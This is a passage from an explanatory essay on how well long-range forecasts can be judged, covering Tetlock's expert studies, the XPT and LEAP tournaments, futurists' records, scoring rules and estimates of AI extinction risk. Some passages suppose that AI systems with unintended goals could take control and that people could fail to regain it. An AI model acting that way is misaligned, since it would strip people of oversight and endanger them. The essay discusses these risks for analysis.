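| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
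| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

The base-rate column is a demanding comparison because it assumes a forecaster who knew in advance how often such events would happen, which nobody did in 1988 or 1997. Both groups still beat it at 10 and 25 years. When the nuclear experts put a country's chance above 50%, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-experts, so they didn't succeed by giving every country a high probability.

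In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes* (2023), the political scientist Paul Poast suggests why expertise helped in forecasting which countries would build nuclear bombs but not which borders would change. He argues that building a bomb is so technical that people who only read the news will overestimate how easy it is, whereas border disputes take less special knowledge to understand. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023), a reply to commentators by Tetlock and his co-authors, takes up the political scientist Daniel Treisman's idea of "causal regularity", which is that long-range forecasting works best when the same few causes keep producing the outcome. Every country that wants a bomb needs certain materials, engineers, and leaders willing to put up with sanctions, while borders move for various local reasons. Treisman adds that expertise helps only if the causes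 are regular enough to learn but not so obvious that everyone sees them.

A third commentator, Etel Solingen, suspects that the non-experts relied too heavily on one general theory, popular at the time, that states in a lawless world will arm themselves if they can. The average forecasts fit this suspicion. Non-experts gave Japan and South Korea a 10% chance each of becoming declared nuclear powers within 25 years, and Taiwan 7%. Experts gave Japan and South Korea 5% each and Taiwan 1%, presumably because they put more weight on alliances, sanctions and domestic politics. Forecasters who predict humanity's future from a single theory of intelligence or progress may be making the same mistake.

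### Easy questions in a quiet period

The researchers acknowledge the study's weaknesses. The samples were tiny, the measures of expertise were crude, and participants spent only about a minute on each country. Participants had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, rounding down to zero any chance that seemed closer to zero than to 10%. As a result, 65% of all answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, but it makes it impossible to tell whether a forecaster meant 4% or one in a million, and many disagreements about human extinction fall within that range.

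The paper also concedes that its design favored the forecasters by "posing easy questions in a placid period of history". The researchers wanted to find out whether any long-range political forecasting was possible, so they chose questions that forecasters had a fair chance of getting right. Their result refutes the claim that nobody can ever forecast accurately 25 years ahead, but it doesn't show how often people can.

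The scores also depend on luck. In 1997 the participants estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat. The experts on nuclear weapons put it at 5% over ten years and 11% over 25 years, and the others put it at 13% and 18%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If a nuclear war had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse on these questions, averaging 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73. Tetlock and colleagues point out that nobody knows whether the true risk was 5% a year and the world was lucky, or a billion times smaller. Even at 5% a year, the world would have had a 28% chance of getting through those 25 years without a nuclear war.

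They recommend scoring forecasts of catastrophe with a logarithmic rule instead. The score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Someone who gave 1% to a war that then broke out would score 4.6, and someone who gave 10% would score 2.3. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, which are much closer together. The logarithmic rule gives forecasters a stronger reason not to dismiss a disaster, but it still can't show who underestimated the danger until the disaster happens.

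The paper also projects the forecasters' errors a century ahead, using the curve

*B(t)* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/α)^−β)

where *t* is the number of years ahead, α is the horizon at which the error reaches 0.5, and β controls how the error grows. On this projection, the nuclear experts would still beat someone who always answers 50%, even a hundred years ahead. Forecasters of borders would do no better than that after a little more than fifty years. However, the researchers fitted the curve to only three horizons, the longest of them 25 years. Always answering 50% is also a very weak strategy for events that rarely happen.

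### Three years of AI forecasts

More recent evidence covers a much shorter period but includes AI. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity. They included experts on those threats and superforecasters, people with a record of accuracy on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025 in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

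Both groups badly underestimated AI progress. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for top school students. According to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts 8.6%. For AI scores on three standard tests, MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, superforecasters gave the actual results probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% respectively, and experts gave them 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

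Four misses in the same direction suggest that the forecasters misjudged the pace of AI in general, although events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Progress in the same kind of system probably caused all four misses, so they are not independent evidence. AI has since gone beyond school mathematics and now proves new theorems.

The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 10,000 tonnes that year, but superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and experts 60 times as much. Assuming that technology always arrives sooner than forecasters think would have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

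Overall, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suits both rules.

The organisers had also hoped that accuracy on short-range questions would show whose long-range forecasts to trust, but the correlations between participants' short-range accuracy and their estimates of long-range risks were all close to zero. One likely reason is that participants who feared for humanity gave much the same answers to many of the short-range questions as those who didn't, so their results couldn't favour either group. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have affirmed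 by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters put the probability at 1% and experts at 9%.

### Why old forecasts teach so little

Researchers could avoid decades of waiting by scoring predictions that people made long ago. Muehlhauser tried this and identified seven reasons why it is so hard to learn from them, including vague wording, missing data and the lack of a simple method for comparison.

Fourth, forecasters rarely said how confident they were, so nobody can check their calibration. Fifth, forecasters often had little incentive to be accurate, because nobody planned to check. Muehlhauser found no sign that anyone connected with even the most prominent exercises had ever scored the forecasts. Sixth, when one method did better than another, the studies usually couldn't show why, because nobody had randomly assigned forecasters to methods. Seventh, the old exercises may not resemble the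 forecasts people need now, which cover other subjects and come from people with different training.

The fourth problem makes it hard to judge *The Year 2000*, one of the most famous of these exercises. The 1967 book, by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and his colleague Anthony Wiener, lists 100 technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. According to Muehlhauser (2017), Richard Albright later asked eight experts to rate each prediction on a scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?". By the panel's average ratings, about 45% of the predictions were accurate. Direct satellite television broadcasts and the business use of computers were rated highest. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the lowest.

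Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they themselves would probably agree in 90–95% of cases. The probability this implies is unclear, but Muehlhauser found a clue in their second list, of 25 "less likely" innovations. They called these even-money bets "give or take a factor of five", meaning odds between 1 to 5 and 5 to 1, or probabilities between about 17% and 83%. If the innovations on the first list were more likely than those on the second, Kahn and Wiener must have given each of them a probability above 83%.

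Muehlhauser concludes that the forecasters were hugely overconfident. If they had given 90% to each of 100 predictions and 45 had come true, their Brier score would have been 0.45, worse than the 0.25 they would have earned by answering 50% every time. The same list would look respectable if they had given each prediction a roughly even chance.

### The dispute over futurists

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, takes the kinder view of Kahn and Wiener in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. He agrees that past forecasters were overconfident but thinks they could still make interesting predictions that had a reasonable chance of coming true. To test this, he asked the research firm Arb to look at three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. They were famous for their stories, so he wasn't picking people already known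 for accurate predictions. Arb scored hundreds of predictions, all from the writers' non-fiction. Leech (2022) sums up the result in *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance* by saying the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either".

The table gives the results for predictions at least 30 years ahead. Karnofsky's hit rate leaves out predictions that Arb called ambiguous or near misses, and the last column gives the hit rate if they all count as wrong.

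| | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous or near miss | Karnofsky's hit rate | Hit rate if these count as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky finds Asimov impressive because so many of his correct predictions weren't obvious. In 1964, Asimov wrote that by 2014 only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars and that people would read documents on the screens of their phones. He also wrongly expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky thinks that Heinlein did badly and that many of his correct predictions were hard to interpret or very obvious. He does credit Heinlein with predicting that humanity would not go extinct, which he guesses many people doubted at the time.

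In September 2022 the software engineer Dan Luu published a much harsher assessment, based on Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Luu judged 7% of Ray Kurzweil's predictions correct, 3% of those by the physicist Michio Kaku and 10% of those by Patrick Dixon. Several others were too vague to score or had mostly made predictions about years that haven't come yet.

Much of the gap between these results comes from the choice of futurists. Kurzweil is the only one both writers discuss, so they are mostly judging different predictions. But Luu also went through some of Arb's work and would have graded more strictly.

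Luu drops ambiguous predictions but counts near misses as wrong, whereas Arb's figures combine the two categories. Luu's method would therefore give hit rates somewhere between the last two columns of the table if Luu accepted Arb's other decisions, but Luu does not. For example, Arb gave a rating of "unambiguously right" to a mere question about whether computers would make professional sport too predictable. Luu would leave it out because no outcome could have made it false, and would also leave out statements that something "may well" happen.

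They also combine ratings differently. Volunteers rated Kurzweil's 1999 predictions about 2019 from 1 (true) to 5 (false). Karnofsky relies on the share of all ratings in each category, and 12% of the ratings were "true". Luu objects that volunteers skipped questions as they pleased, so this share is a poor measure of how many predictions came true. Luu instead averages the ratings for each prediction and finds that only 3 of 105 round to "true".

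The objection to Karnofsky's method is sound, but averaging is also biased, because disagreement between raters pulls scores towards the middle. If seven people rate a prediction 1 and three rate it 5, the average is 2.2, which rounds to "weakly true" even though most raters called it simply true. Although 52% of the ratings were "false", only 32 of the 105 predictions, about 30%, average out as "false".

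Finally, Karnofsky and Luu weigh boldness differently. Karnofsky is willing to forgive many misses if the hits are surprising. Luu replies that Kurzweil's hits were mostly tame, such as his prediction that cochlear implants would be in wide use by 2019, while his bold predictions failed. In 2001, for instance, Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to life expectancy every year.

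Karnofsky's looser standard is reasonable for deciding which possibilities deserve attention. The stricter one suits sweeping forecasts better, because much of what they claim depends on words like "everyone" and "will". A disaster that killed half of humanity would come close to fulfilling the forecast that everyone will die, but it would leave about four billion people alive.

Luu also looked for habits that separated good forecasters from bad ones. The bad ones tended to apply one or two big ideas to every subject and rarely examined their past mistakes. This was as true of pessimists as of optimists. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and when this didn't happen he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s". The people who did well mostly knew a subject in depth, such as the Microsoft executives who predicted much of the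 internet's development in memos from the 1990s. But Luu chose these successful examples from memory and acknowledges that this could introduce bias.

Karnofsky believes today's AI forecasts deserve more trust than the science-fiction writers' remarks, because researchers have spent thousands of hours on them, practised calibration and stated probabilities. Luu answers that stating a probability doesn't help if it depends on a guess. In one model behind those forecasts, the chance of AI transforming the world ranges from 34% to 88% depending on how much cheaper computing becomes, and Luu says the people who estimated this price change weren't experts on computer hardware. That is a good reason not to trust the model's output very far. But readers can see from the model which assumption matters most, so someone who knows more about chips can replace it.

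### From ordinary questions to an unprecedented outcome

Success with slow-changing variables is most relevant to the parts of an AI forecast that have regular causes. For example, whether companies will train much larger models in five years depends on chips, electricity and money. People who follow the industry closely may predict this better than others, as the nuclear experts did in their field. Such success is less relevant to whether a superintelligence would leave people alive, because nobody has seen a case from which to learn the causes.

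The risk analyst Nassim Taleb and his co-authors have accused Tetlock's research programme of pretending that tournaments can measure the risk of extreme events. In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) deny that this was ever the programme's purpose and reject the idea that people must choose between improving probability estimates and warning about systemic risk. But Taleb's worry applies to anyone who does use a forecaster's score to measure the risk of extreme events. If the true risk of a catastrophe is 2% a year, someone who says 0% every year will have a better score than someone who correctly says 2%, until the year it happens.

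This matters most for forecasts of continuity, which have the best record. In the XPT, individuals couldn't beat the assumption of no change. The economist Bryan Caplan has won 23 out of 23 public bets, according to Luu, mostly by betting against people who made dramatic claims. This is good evidence that most dramatic claims are wrong. But as Luu notes, Caplan's method will never predict a big change until that change is already very likely, so it can't show that no such change is coming. The failures of Ehrlich and Kurzweil are similarly limited evidence. They are a reason to distrust confident forecasts of doom and abundance that rest on one big idea, but they don't establish how likely either outcome is.

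Conditional forecasts may never build up a record. Poast recalls that in 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to instability and war. Many people count this as a failure, but Mearsheimer had assumed that the NATO alliance would dissolve, and it expanded instead. Poast thinks this makes the forecast look "quite accurate", but that is too generous, since the forecast was never tested. The forecast by Yudkowsky and Soares also can't be tested unless someone builds a superintelligence.

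A good record therefore supports a forecaster more on some steps of an argument than on others. Someone who has correctly predicted the cost and abilities of AI models for several years should be taken seriously on Carlsmith's first premise, that powerful planning systems will become possible and affordable. Her record supports her much less on the fifth, that people would fail to regain control once such systems had begun to take it, because none of the questions she got right involved anything like that.

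## Putting a probability on the outcome

Nobody has a track record of predicting human extinction, yet anyone who wants to act on such a forecast needs some idea of how likely it is. Words such as "will" and "might" don't provide one. In 1961 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave a force of Cuban exiles about a 30% chance of toppling Fidel Castro. In writing, they told President Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The general who wrote this meant "not too good", but Kennedy thought it meant the odds were good and authorised the Bay of Pigs invasion.

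In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested whether numbers carry more information than words. They took 888,328 forecasts on 380 questions about world politics and rounded each one to match vaguer ways of speaking. The average Brier score got 31% worse with two categories (roughly "likely" and "unlikely"), 12% worse with three, and up to 2% worse with seven. But the forecasters were looking an average of only 76 days ahead, so although the result is a good reason to use numbers for next spring's election, it doesn't show that anyone can tell a 3% chance from a 5% chance for the year 2100.

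Numbers also let people check whether a set of beliefs is consistent. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance that AI will end humanity at one in a million. She also thinks there is a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack will shut down the national power grid for a day, and says that if this happened she would raise her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. These figures can't all be right, because they put the chance of a blackout followed by extinction at 1% of one in a thousand, or one in 100,000, which is ten times her estimate for extinction overall. The problem would have been harder to notice if she had said "extremely unlikely" and "a bit more worrying".

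### How yearly risk adds up

A small risk can become a large one if people run it every year. If the chance of a catastrophe is *f* each year, the chance of avoiding it for *T* years in a row is (1 − *f*) to the power *T*, so the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*

At 1% a year, this comes to 63.4% over a century. At 0.1% a year it is 9.5%.

The formula assumes that the yearly risk stays constant and that the years are independent. Suppose instead that the risk starts at 1% and falls by a twentieth of its value each year as people learn to manage the technology. The total risk over a century is only about 18%, and it barely rises after that.

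The years also stop being independent if a forecaster doesn't know the yearly risk. Say she thinks AI is equally likely to carry a risk of 2% a year or none. Her estimate is 1% for the first year but 43% for the century, because there is a 50% chance that the risk is zero every year. Each safe year is also evidence that AI carries no risk. After fifty safe years, she should lower her probability that AI is dangerous from 50% to 27%.

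Assuming a constant rate of risk makes much more sense for asteroids than for AI. If superintelligence is dangerous, most of the danger may come in the few years after somebody first builds it.

### What forecasters have estimated

The most elaborate attempt to put numbers on these risks is still the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 0.25% or less, and a quarter said 12% or more. For extinction from any cause, Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives medians of 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear war, so part of the disagreement about AI probably comes from different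 views of how dangerous the world is in general.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that few participants changed their minds during four months of arguing, even though they were offered money for persuading others. They say this would be puzzling if participants had been patiently weighing evidence. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely because they would not face the embarrassment of being proved wrong for decades. In support, they report that the people most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones.

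The arguments may also have failed because the tournament was poorly organised. In the comments on the institute's announcement, participants recalled messy notes, team-mates known only by usernames, and replies that took more than a week. One commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. So the tournament is weak evidence that better-organised arguments would fail too.

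Most newer estimates concern other outcomes. *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* reports that AI researchers gave a median probability of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction, in a survey Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* reports that 59 people attending a summit on existential risk in February 2026 gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, with answers ranging from 5% to 95%.

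The LEAP survey of May and June 2026 asked about a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, and a rapid scenario, in which it matches or beats the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

| Survey | Who answered | Outcome by 2100 | Median |
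|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, 2022 | AI experts | AI causes human extinction | 3% |
| XPT, 2022 | Superforecasters | AI causes human extinction | 0.38% |
| LEAP, 2026, slow progress | Experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026, rapid progress | Experts | AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people | 10% |
| Summit, 2026 | AI safety leaders | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 25% |

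These figures don't form a trend. The summit drew people who had already decided that existential risk was worth devoting their careers to, and one of them put the probability of extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. LEAP's definition of catastrophe includes outcomes in which nearly 90% of humanity survives, so someone could give catastrophe a 10% probability and extinction a far lower one.

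The LEAP medians also suggest that experts expect the yearly risk of catastrophe to fall after 2050. If AI progress is rapid, they put the chance of catastrophe at 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Treated as one person's beliefs, these figures imply a risk of about 0.2% a year between 2030 and 2050 and about 0.1% a year from then until 2100.

Headlines about "catastrophe" can refer to much smaller events than readers might expect. *New paper*, a forum post about a survey of 272 experts, reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 types of AI risk more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, but a financial loss of over $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic.

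### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor think that none of the extinction estimates has a sound basis. In their 2024 essay for Normal Tech, they argue that a forecaster can convince a sceptic only with past cases, a reliable theory, or personal judgement backed by a good track record, and that none of these supports the estimates.

Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases because they have records of many similar drivers. Their estimates might vary by 20% depending on which drivers they compare, which is accurate enough for selling insurance. Political forecasters have more trouble, but they can still compare a possible Greek exit from the euro with past failed negotiations or with states leaving other international agreements. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that similarity is a matter of degree, but they think human extinction by AI is so unlike any past event that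 no reference class is useful.

Scott Alexander replies to this kind of objection in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*. He argues that people know quite a lot that bears on the question. Most technologies don't destroy the world, so the starting estimate should be low, but AI is more likely to destroy it than a new way of cracking walnuts. People who assess the risk of nuclear war have a similar problem, since only one war has involved nuclear weapons, but they still have to judge which events would make another more likely.

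These comparisons are good enough to cast doubt on a forecast of near-certain doom that rests on nothing else, but they can't settle whether the risk is 0.1% or 5%. Even plentiful data may not help much. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, shows this with terrorism. Researchers have recorded the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks, and the numbers follow a regular curve on which larger attacks are steadily rarer. Extending that curve to the whole human population gives a 3-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism within 50 years. But the data cover only about three powers of ten, and the forecast extends them by seven more. The exponent that sets the curve's steepness also varied between 1.5 and 3 during the period. Over seven powers of ten, that difference alone changes the answer by a factor of about 30 billion.

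The second way to justify a probability is with a theory. Astronomers have never seen an asteroid wipe out a civilisation, but they have seen thousands of small impacts and can use physics to work out how often larger ones should occur. Narayanan and Kapoor find nothing comparable for AI. Some forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but this assumption is shaky and doesn't address whether people would lose control.

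A reader of *Unprecedented catastrophes have non-canonical probabilities*, a 2026 post that takes a similar view, objected that people can learn a great deal about AI from what they already know of algorithms, economics and politics. The reader imagined aliens who see a Moon-sized object heading straight for their planet and can predict the result from physics alone, even though the planet has never had an impact. The post's author agreed, but replied that the aliens know the mechanism, whereas people who argue about AI disagree about what it is.

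Under Bayes' rule, evidence should shift someone's belief between two theories only if one theory makes that evidence more probable than the other does. If a theory of doom and a theory of safety both predict everything that has happened so far, another uneventful year shouldn't change anyone's mind. Some evidence may even increase disagreement. When an AI model finds thousands of software flaws, one camp may see a new weapon and the other a better way to repair software.

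This explains some of the stubborn disagreement in the XPT, but the disagreement doesn't have to last. Suppose two people give a theory of doom probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, and they agree that a certain test result is three times as likely if the theory is true. One such result moves them to 0.3% and 50%, which are still far apart. Nine independent results like this would move them to 95% and over 99.9%. It is hard to find nine tests that both people accept in advance. Experiments on whether developers can correct unintended goals are candidates, and the post recommends agreeing on early signs that both sides would interpret in the same way.

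The remaining basis for a probability is personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor call such probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". Alexander answers that someone who gives a number claims no more knowledge than someone who says "unlikely", and is only being clearer. Alexander is right about what a probability means but gives too little weight to how people hear it, since "3%" sounds like the result of a calculation.

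Someone who refuses to give a number is still judging how likely the outcome is. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). One of their readers asked how they could know this if nobody can estimate the risk. Their continuity forecast has the same weakness, since there is no reference class of worlds that absorbed advanced AI gradually. There is also no reference class of worlds that advanced AI made rich.

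### Can anyone measure skill at rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that when a forecaster has no data or theory to support her estimate of extinction risk, her record on elections gives us little reason to trust it. They also argue that scoring rules barely penalize forecasters for exaggerating small risks.

They support the second point with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always gives an event's true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are evenly distributed between 0% and 100%. They calculate that an organiser would need about a hundred million forecasts from each forecaster to have a 95% chance of seeing F outscore G under the logarithmic rule, or about a trillion under the Brier score. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's mistake.

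These figures are so large because F and G forecast *different* events, so differences in luck on ordinary questions obscure the tiny difference in skill. If both forecasters answer the same questions, luck affects their scores in similar ways, and most of it cancels out when the scores are compared.

The following calculation is not in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, but it keeps their other assumptions. Call G's minimum ε. F and G differ only when the true probability is below ε. Over all questions, F's average advantage under the logarithmic rule is about ε²/4 per question, and the standard deviation of the difference is about ε/2. F has roughly a 95% chance of being ahead when the average advantage is 1.645 times its standard error, which takes this many questions:

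*N* ≈ (1.645 × (ε/2) ÷ (ε²/4))² ≈ 10.8/ε²

With a minimum of 1%, *N* is about 108,000, roughly a thousandth of Narayanan and Kapoor's figure. Under the Brier score, *N* is about 8.1/ε², or 81,000. An organiser could reduce *N* further by asking only about events with true probabilities below 1%. F and G would then differ on every question, so about 1,080 questions would be enough under the logarithmic rule. These figures are approximate, and reaching a full 95% takes about a quarter more questions.

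Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives a 1% chance to each of 300 unrelated events and her estimates are right, there is only about a 5% chance that none of the events will happen. If none does, she has either been unlucky or set her estimates too high.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that exaggerated small risks can't be detected, though they are right about extremely small ones. If G's minimum were one in a million, even a test consisting only of rarer events would need over ten million questions.

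The deeper obstacle is that extinction doesn't belong to any series of comparable events. An organiser could collect a thousand rare events, such as coups, dam failures and large earthquakes, and find out who estimates them well. However many such events were added, we still wouldn't know whether that skill extends to superintelligence. In the XPT, accuracy on short-range questions didn't even help identify which long-range estimates to trust.

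### Why the estimates differ so much

Among AI experts who estimated the chance of extinction within about five years, titotal found answers from one in 10 to one in 100 billion. One reason is that probabilities have no natural lower limit. Someone guessing the population of Tanzania knows it is between ten thousand and 20 billion, which limits how wrong even a terrible guess can be. A guess about the chance of extinction has no similar limit and could be off by a factor of a million.

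The wording of a question can produce errors of about that size. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 912 college graduates for percentages, and their median estimates were 5% for extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up, people from the same sample saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and were asked to complete the phrase "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

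titotal puts this down to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever numbers come to mind first. "1 in X" makes people think of lotteries, while percentages make them think of numbers between 1 and 100. However, the follow-up changed the format and added the examples at the same time, so nobody can tell which of the two did more. An employee of the institute suggested in the comments on Forecasting Research Institute's announcement that experts and superforecasters would be less easily swayed. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller could turn 3% into something much less alarming, or the reverse.

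Modesty can also lead people to inaccurate probabilities. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about volcanoes and is asked whether the one under Yellowstone will have a giant eruption within 50 years. He thinks it would be arrogant to say he is 99% sure it won't, so he gives a 5% chance of an eruption. Geologists' figures imply a chance of about one in 14,000, which makes his estimate about 700 times too high.

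Sometimes, though, uncertainty should raise an estimate. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that the risk is one in ten thousand, but thinks there is a 10% chance that her whole view of AI is mistaken and the risk is 20%. Her overall probability is about 2%, nearly all of it from the possibility that she is wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor count the pull towards the top of a forecaster's range as a source of inflated estimates, but here the higher figure is the correct average. The man with the volcano was mistaken because, unlike her, he had no particular reason to think a high figure might be right.

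Other biases can raise or lower estimates. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and that giving a high estimate of doom can signal membership in the AI safety community. titotal adds that once a respected person has said 5%, others may settle near that figure. titotal also lists biases that lower estimates, including expecting the future to resemble the present and wanting to avoid frightening information. Nobody can correct a published estimate for these biases without knowing how strong each one is.

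The spread is also less alarming than it looks. A superforecaster who says one in a trillion and another who says one in a million disagree by a factor of a million, but hardly any decision depends on which is right. The hundredfold gap between 0.1% and 10% matters far more.

### Ranges and imprecise probabilities

A forecaster who can't defend a single number can give a range, but readers need to know what it covers. The range of 0.25% to 12% in the XPT shows disagreement among AI experts, not how unsure any one of them was. Karger, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured both across the LEAP questions and found that each accounted for roughly half of the total variation. Reporting only how much the experts' best guesses differ therefore leaves out about half of the uncertainty.

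A third kind of range, called an imprecise probability, reflects how little the evidence settles. It is a set of probabilities that the forecaster considers compatible with what she knows. She declines to say that any of them is more likely than the others.

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, by Lohn (2026) of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends a related method that uses two numbers, Belief and Plausibility. Lohn explains it with a six-sided die of which someone has seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so Belief in a star is 1/6. Two are known to be blank, so at most four could have a star, and Plausibility is 4/6. The gap between the two numbers represents the observer's ignorance. To get a single probability, the observer has to assume something about the unseen sides. If they resemble the seen ones, the chance of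 a star is 1/3. If each is as likely to have a star as not, it is 5/12.

Two people can give the same probability for different reasons. Lohn considers an expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25%. Her evidence may count 25% towards catastrophe and 75% against it. Or she may have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for catastrophe, 0.3% against, and the rest ignorance. The ratio of evidence for to evidence against is one to three in both cases, but in the first she thinks catastrophe fairly implausible, while in the second she can hardly rule it out.

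The distinction between ignorance and evidence against catastrophe also matters when someone combines opinions. Suppose two independent experts have 15% and 20% confidence in a catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%, because 0.85 × 0.80, or 68%, remains ignorance. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, a standard rule gives only 4%. An organiser who collected just the two percentages couldn't tell which result was right. AI experts who have read the same papers aren't independent, so Lohn suggests a different rule for them that works more like an average.

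Alexander thinks a probability doesn't need to express how much someone knows. He would give a 50% chance of heads both to a fair coin and to a coin he suspects is biased in an unknown direction, and anyone who wants to know how much evidence he has can ask him. He is right about a single toss, but the two estimates respond differently to new evidence. After ten heads in a row, the fair coin still has a 50% chance of landing heads. If every degree of bias was equally likely at the start, the other coin's chance has risen to 11/12, or about 92%. A policymaker who hears "5%" should therefore want to know how much evidence supports it, because an estimate based on little evidence could change a lot after next month's experiment.

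Critics can object that giving a range instead of a single probability makes no difference to a decision. Friedman and colleagues point out that if a probability is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range, its expected value is the midpoint. Someone who says "between 0% and 10%" might then as well say 5%. But a person with an imprecise probability declines to say that every value in the range is equally likely, so the argument doesn't apply to her.

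Declining to give a probability can leave a forecaster unable to advise on a decision. Imagine a precaution that costs $1 billion and would certainly prevent a $100 billion disaster. On a simple comparison of costs, it is worth buying if the chance of the disaster is above 1%. A forecaster whose range runs from 2% to 10% can recommend it, and one whose range runs from 0.01% to 0.5% can advise against it. If her range runs from 0.01% to 10%, she can't do either on that basis. She could decide by the top of the range, but then almost any frightening story with a high upper bound would justify spending the money. Deciding by the bottom would mean ignoring nearly every unprecedented danger.

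An extremely wide range can also prevent her from learning. Suppose she starts with every probability strictly between 0 and 1. Evidence that multiplies the odds of catastrophe by ten raises each probability in the set, but a lower one always takes its place, so the set stays the same. No finite amount of evidence will narrow it. To learn anything, she has to rule out some extreme values at the start, which requires the kind of judgement she was using the range to avoid.

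Lohn concedes that people would still be guessing at Belief and Plausibility, and that the rules for combining them sometimes give strange results. The two numbers are most useful for asking a forecaster how strong the evidence is for an outcome and how strong it is against it. If she says her range runs from 0.1% to 10% because she doesn't know whether developers will notice unintended goals before releasing a model, people can investigate that question. If she can't explain why the two ends differ, the range is no better supported than a single guess.

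## Narrowing the forecast

A forecaster who can only put the risk of extinction somewhere between 0.1% and 10% may still be able to defend a much tighter estimate for a narrower question. She can forecast a shorter period, choose a measurable milestone, add a condition, or consider a single causal pathway. Each restriction makes her forecast easier to support but less informative about what will happen to humanity.

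### A shorter period

A shorter period leaves less time for unforeseen discoveries, but it can also leave out most of the danger. In LEAP, the repeated survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public, the experts expect only about a tenth of the century's risk of catastrophe to come by 2030, even if AI progresses rapidly. To forecast the rest of the century, a forecaster has to assume how the yearly risk will change once AI is far more capable than anything she has observed.

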